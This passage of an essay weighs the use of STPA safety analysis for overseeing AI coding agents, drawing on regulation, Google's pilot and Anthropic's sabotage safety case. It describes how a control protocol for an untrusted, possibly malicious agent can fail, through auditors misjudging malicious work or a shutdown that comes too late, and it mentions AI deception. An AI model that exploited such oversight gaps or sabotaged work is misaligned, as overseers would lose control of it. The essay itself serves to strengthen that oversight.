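SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to disclose their approach but lets them choose it. They must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from internal use. But Carlucci and colleagues argue that neither SB 53 nor the EU code defines loss of control fully enough to guide consistent oversight. There is also no established risk-management standard for general-purpose AI yet. The International Organization for Standardization's general guidelines recommend that companies identify risks systematically, as Mylius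 points out, but companies can interpret "systematically" in many ways.

These rules may not require the invented company to analyse its reviewers. SB 53 applies to the agent's developer, and a coding agent that maintains an ordinary online service probably isn't a high-risk system under the EU Act, though it could be if the service were part of critical infrastructure.

### Recommendation and use

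Researchers have recommended structured methods to AI developers for years. In 2023 Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten risk assessment techniques from other industries, including scenario analysis and STPA. Mylius (2025), in *STPA & AI Control*, argued for STPA in a short talk to AI safety researchers. The analyses of AI systems by Carlucci, Rismani, Barrett and their colleagues show that STPA can be applied to AI, but not that a leading developer has adopted it.

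The nearest example from an AI developer is a pilot at Google, where two engineers working part-time for five months used STPA to study the reliability of its services. According to Mylius, they found defects, and Google estimated that doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot covered ordinary services, not the oversight of AI.

Exercises are more common among outside organisations. RAND and the Institute for Security and Technology have run tabletop exercises about losing control of AI, and the UK government has published scenarios. Developers may hold exercises and pre-mortems without announcing them, especially since a pre-mortem takes only an afternoon. If so, outsiders cannot tell whether the developers found any problems or acted on them.

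Mylius also applied STPA to a published proposal for controlling an untrusted AI agent inside an AI company. The proposal includes human auditors who are regularly tested with simulated attacks. Mylius still found ways the humans could fail. For example, an auditor could judge malicious work trustworthy, or the safety team could shut the agent down too late. A plan can therefore include tests of its human supervisors and still not cover every important decision.

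### Is a heavier analysis worth the trouble?

The simplest objection is the time required. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's first attempt to argue in detail that a deployed model would not cause a catastrophe through sabotage. The work took six months, needed information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine pathways. The August 2026 report has 186 pages. Staff who already spend this long on risk assessment could reasonably resist another method.

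But these figures also show that developers already do large analyses. STPA may require only modest extra work if the same people have already described the monitoring, the code review and the chain of command. Google's pilot used at most ten months of one engineer's time. An analysis of Anthropic's oversight would probably take longer, since it involves far more people and systems, but it could build on existing descriptions.

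Speed is a more serious problem. If an analysis takes six months and the company introduces a stronger model after three, the analysis may be out of date before anyone reads it. Defenders of STPA can answer that the people and procedures change more slowly than the model. The company could keep its control structure and check which assumptions no longer hold for each new model. This would work better for determining who may halt the agent than for estimating how long an engineer would need to notice the damage, which depends heavily on how fast the agent works.

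Developers also make time when they consider a problem urgent. In 2026 Anthropic temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and paused most new product features. This weakens the argument that a fast-moving company can't spare two engineers, though such a pause is easier to justify once the danger is obvious.

Few people have led a large STPA project, and most of those who have work in industries such as aviation. Mylius suggests that language models could do more of the routine analysis because the method is so structured. They could help fill in the method's hundreds of prompts, but the analysis would still need someone who knows, for example, that the engineer on the night shift never receives the alerts.

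The most serious objection for regulators is that a compulsory method could produce paperwork without making anyone safer. Anthropic's policy provides for a yearly outside check on whether the company followed its own procedures, but not on whether the results were any good. A law requiring STPA could easily have the same weakness, because an inspector can count completed tables much more quickly than judge whether the control structure is right. Requiring an owner, a deadline and a test of the remedy for each serious finding would make it harder to pass off empty paperwork as safety work.

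A related argument is that developers won't reach a high level of assurance whatever method they use. Mylius cites Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks AI companies are unlikely to make such strong safety cases because they would have to secure their systems well enough and rule out deception by the AI. Mylius replies that the analysis can still improve a decision to deploy under uncertainty. This seems right, since an engineer who learns that the halt command needs a manager's approval can fix that even if nobody can prove that the agent is safe.

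Doing STPA in stages addresses much of the concern about cost and speed. Mylius recommends starting with the most serious losses and extending the analysis later. The invented company could draw its whole control structure in a day, then examine only permanent data loss and two control actions (halting the agent and exempting a command). With four questions per action, it would have eight questions to answer instead of 20.

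The company may examine only the actions it already worries about and never return to the others. Drawing the whole structure first makes this less likely, because the actions it has put off examining stay visible. The company could then set a date for examining them, or do so sooner if the supplier replaces the model.
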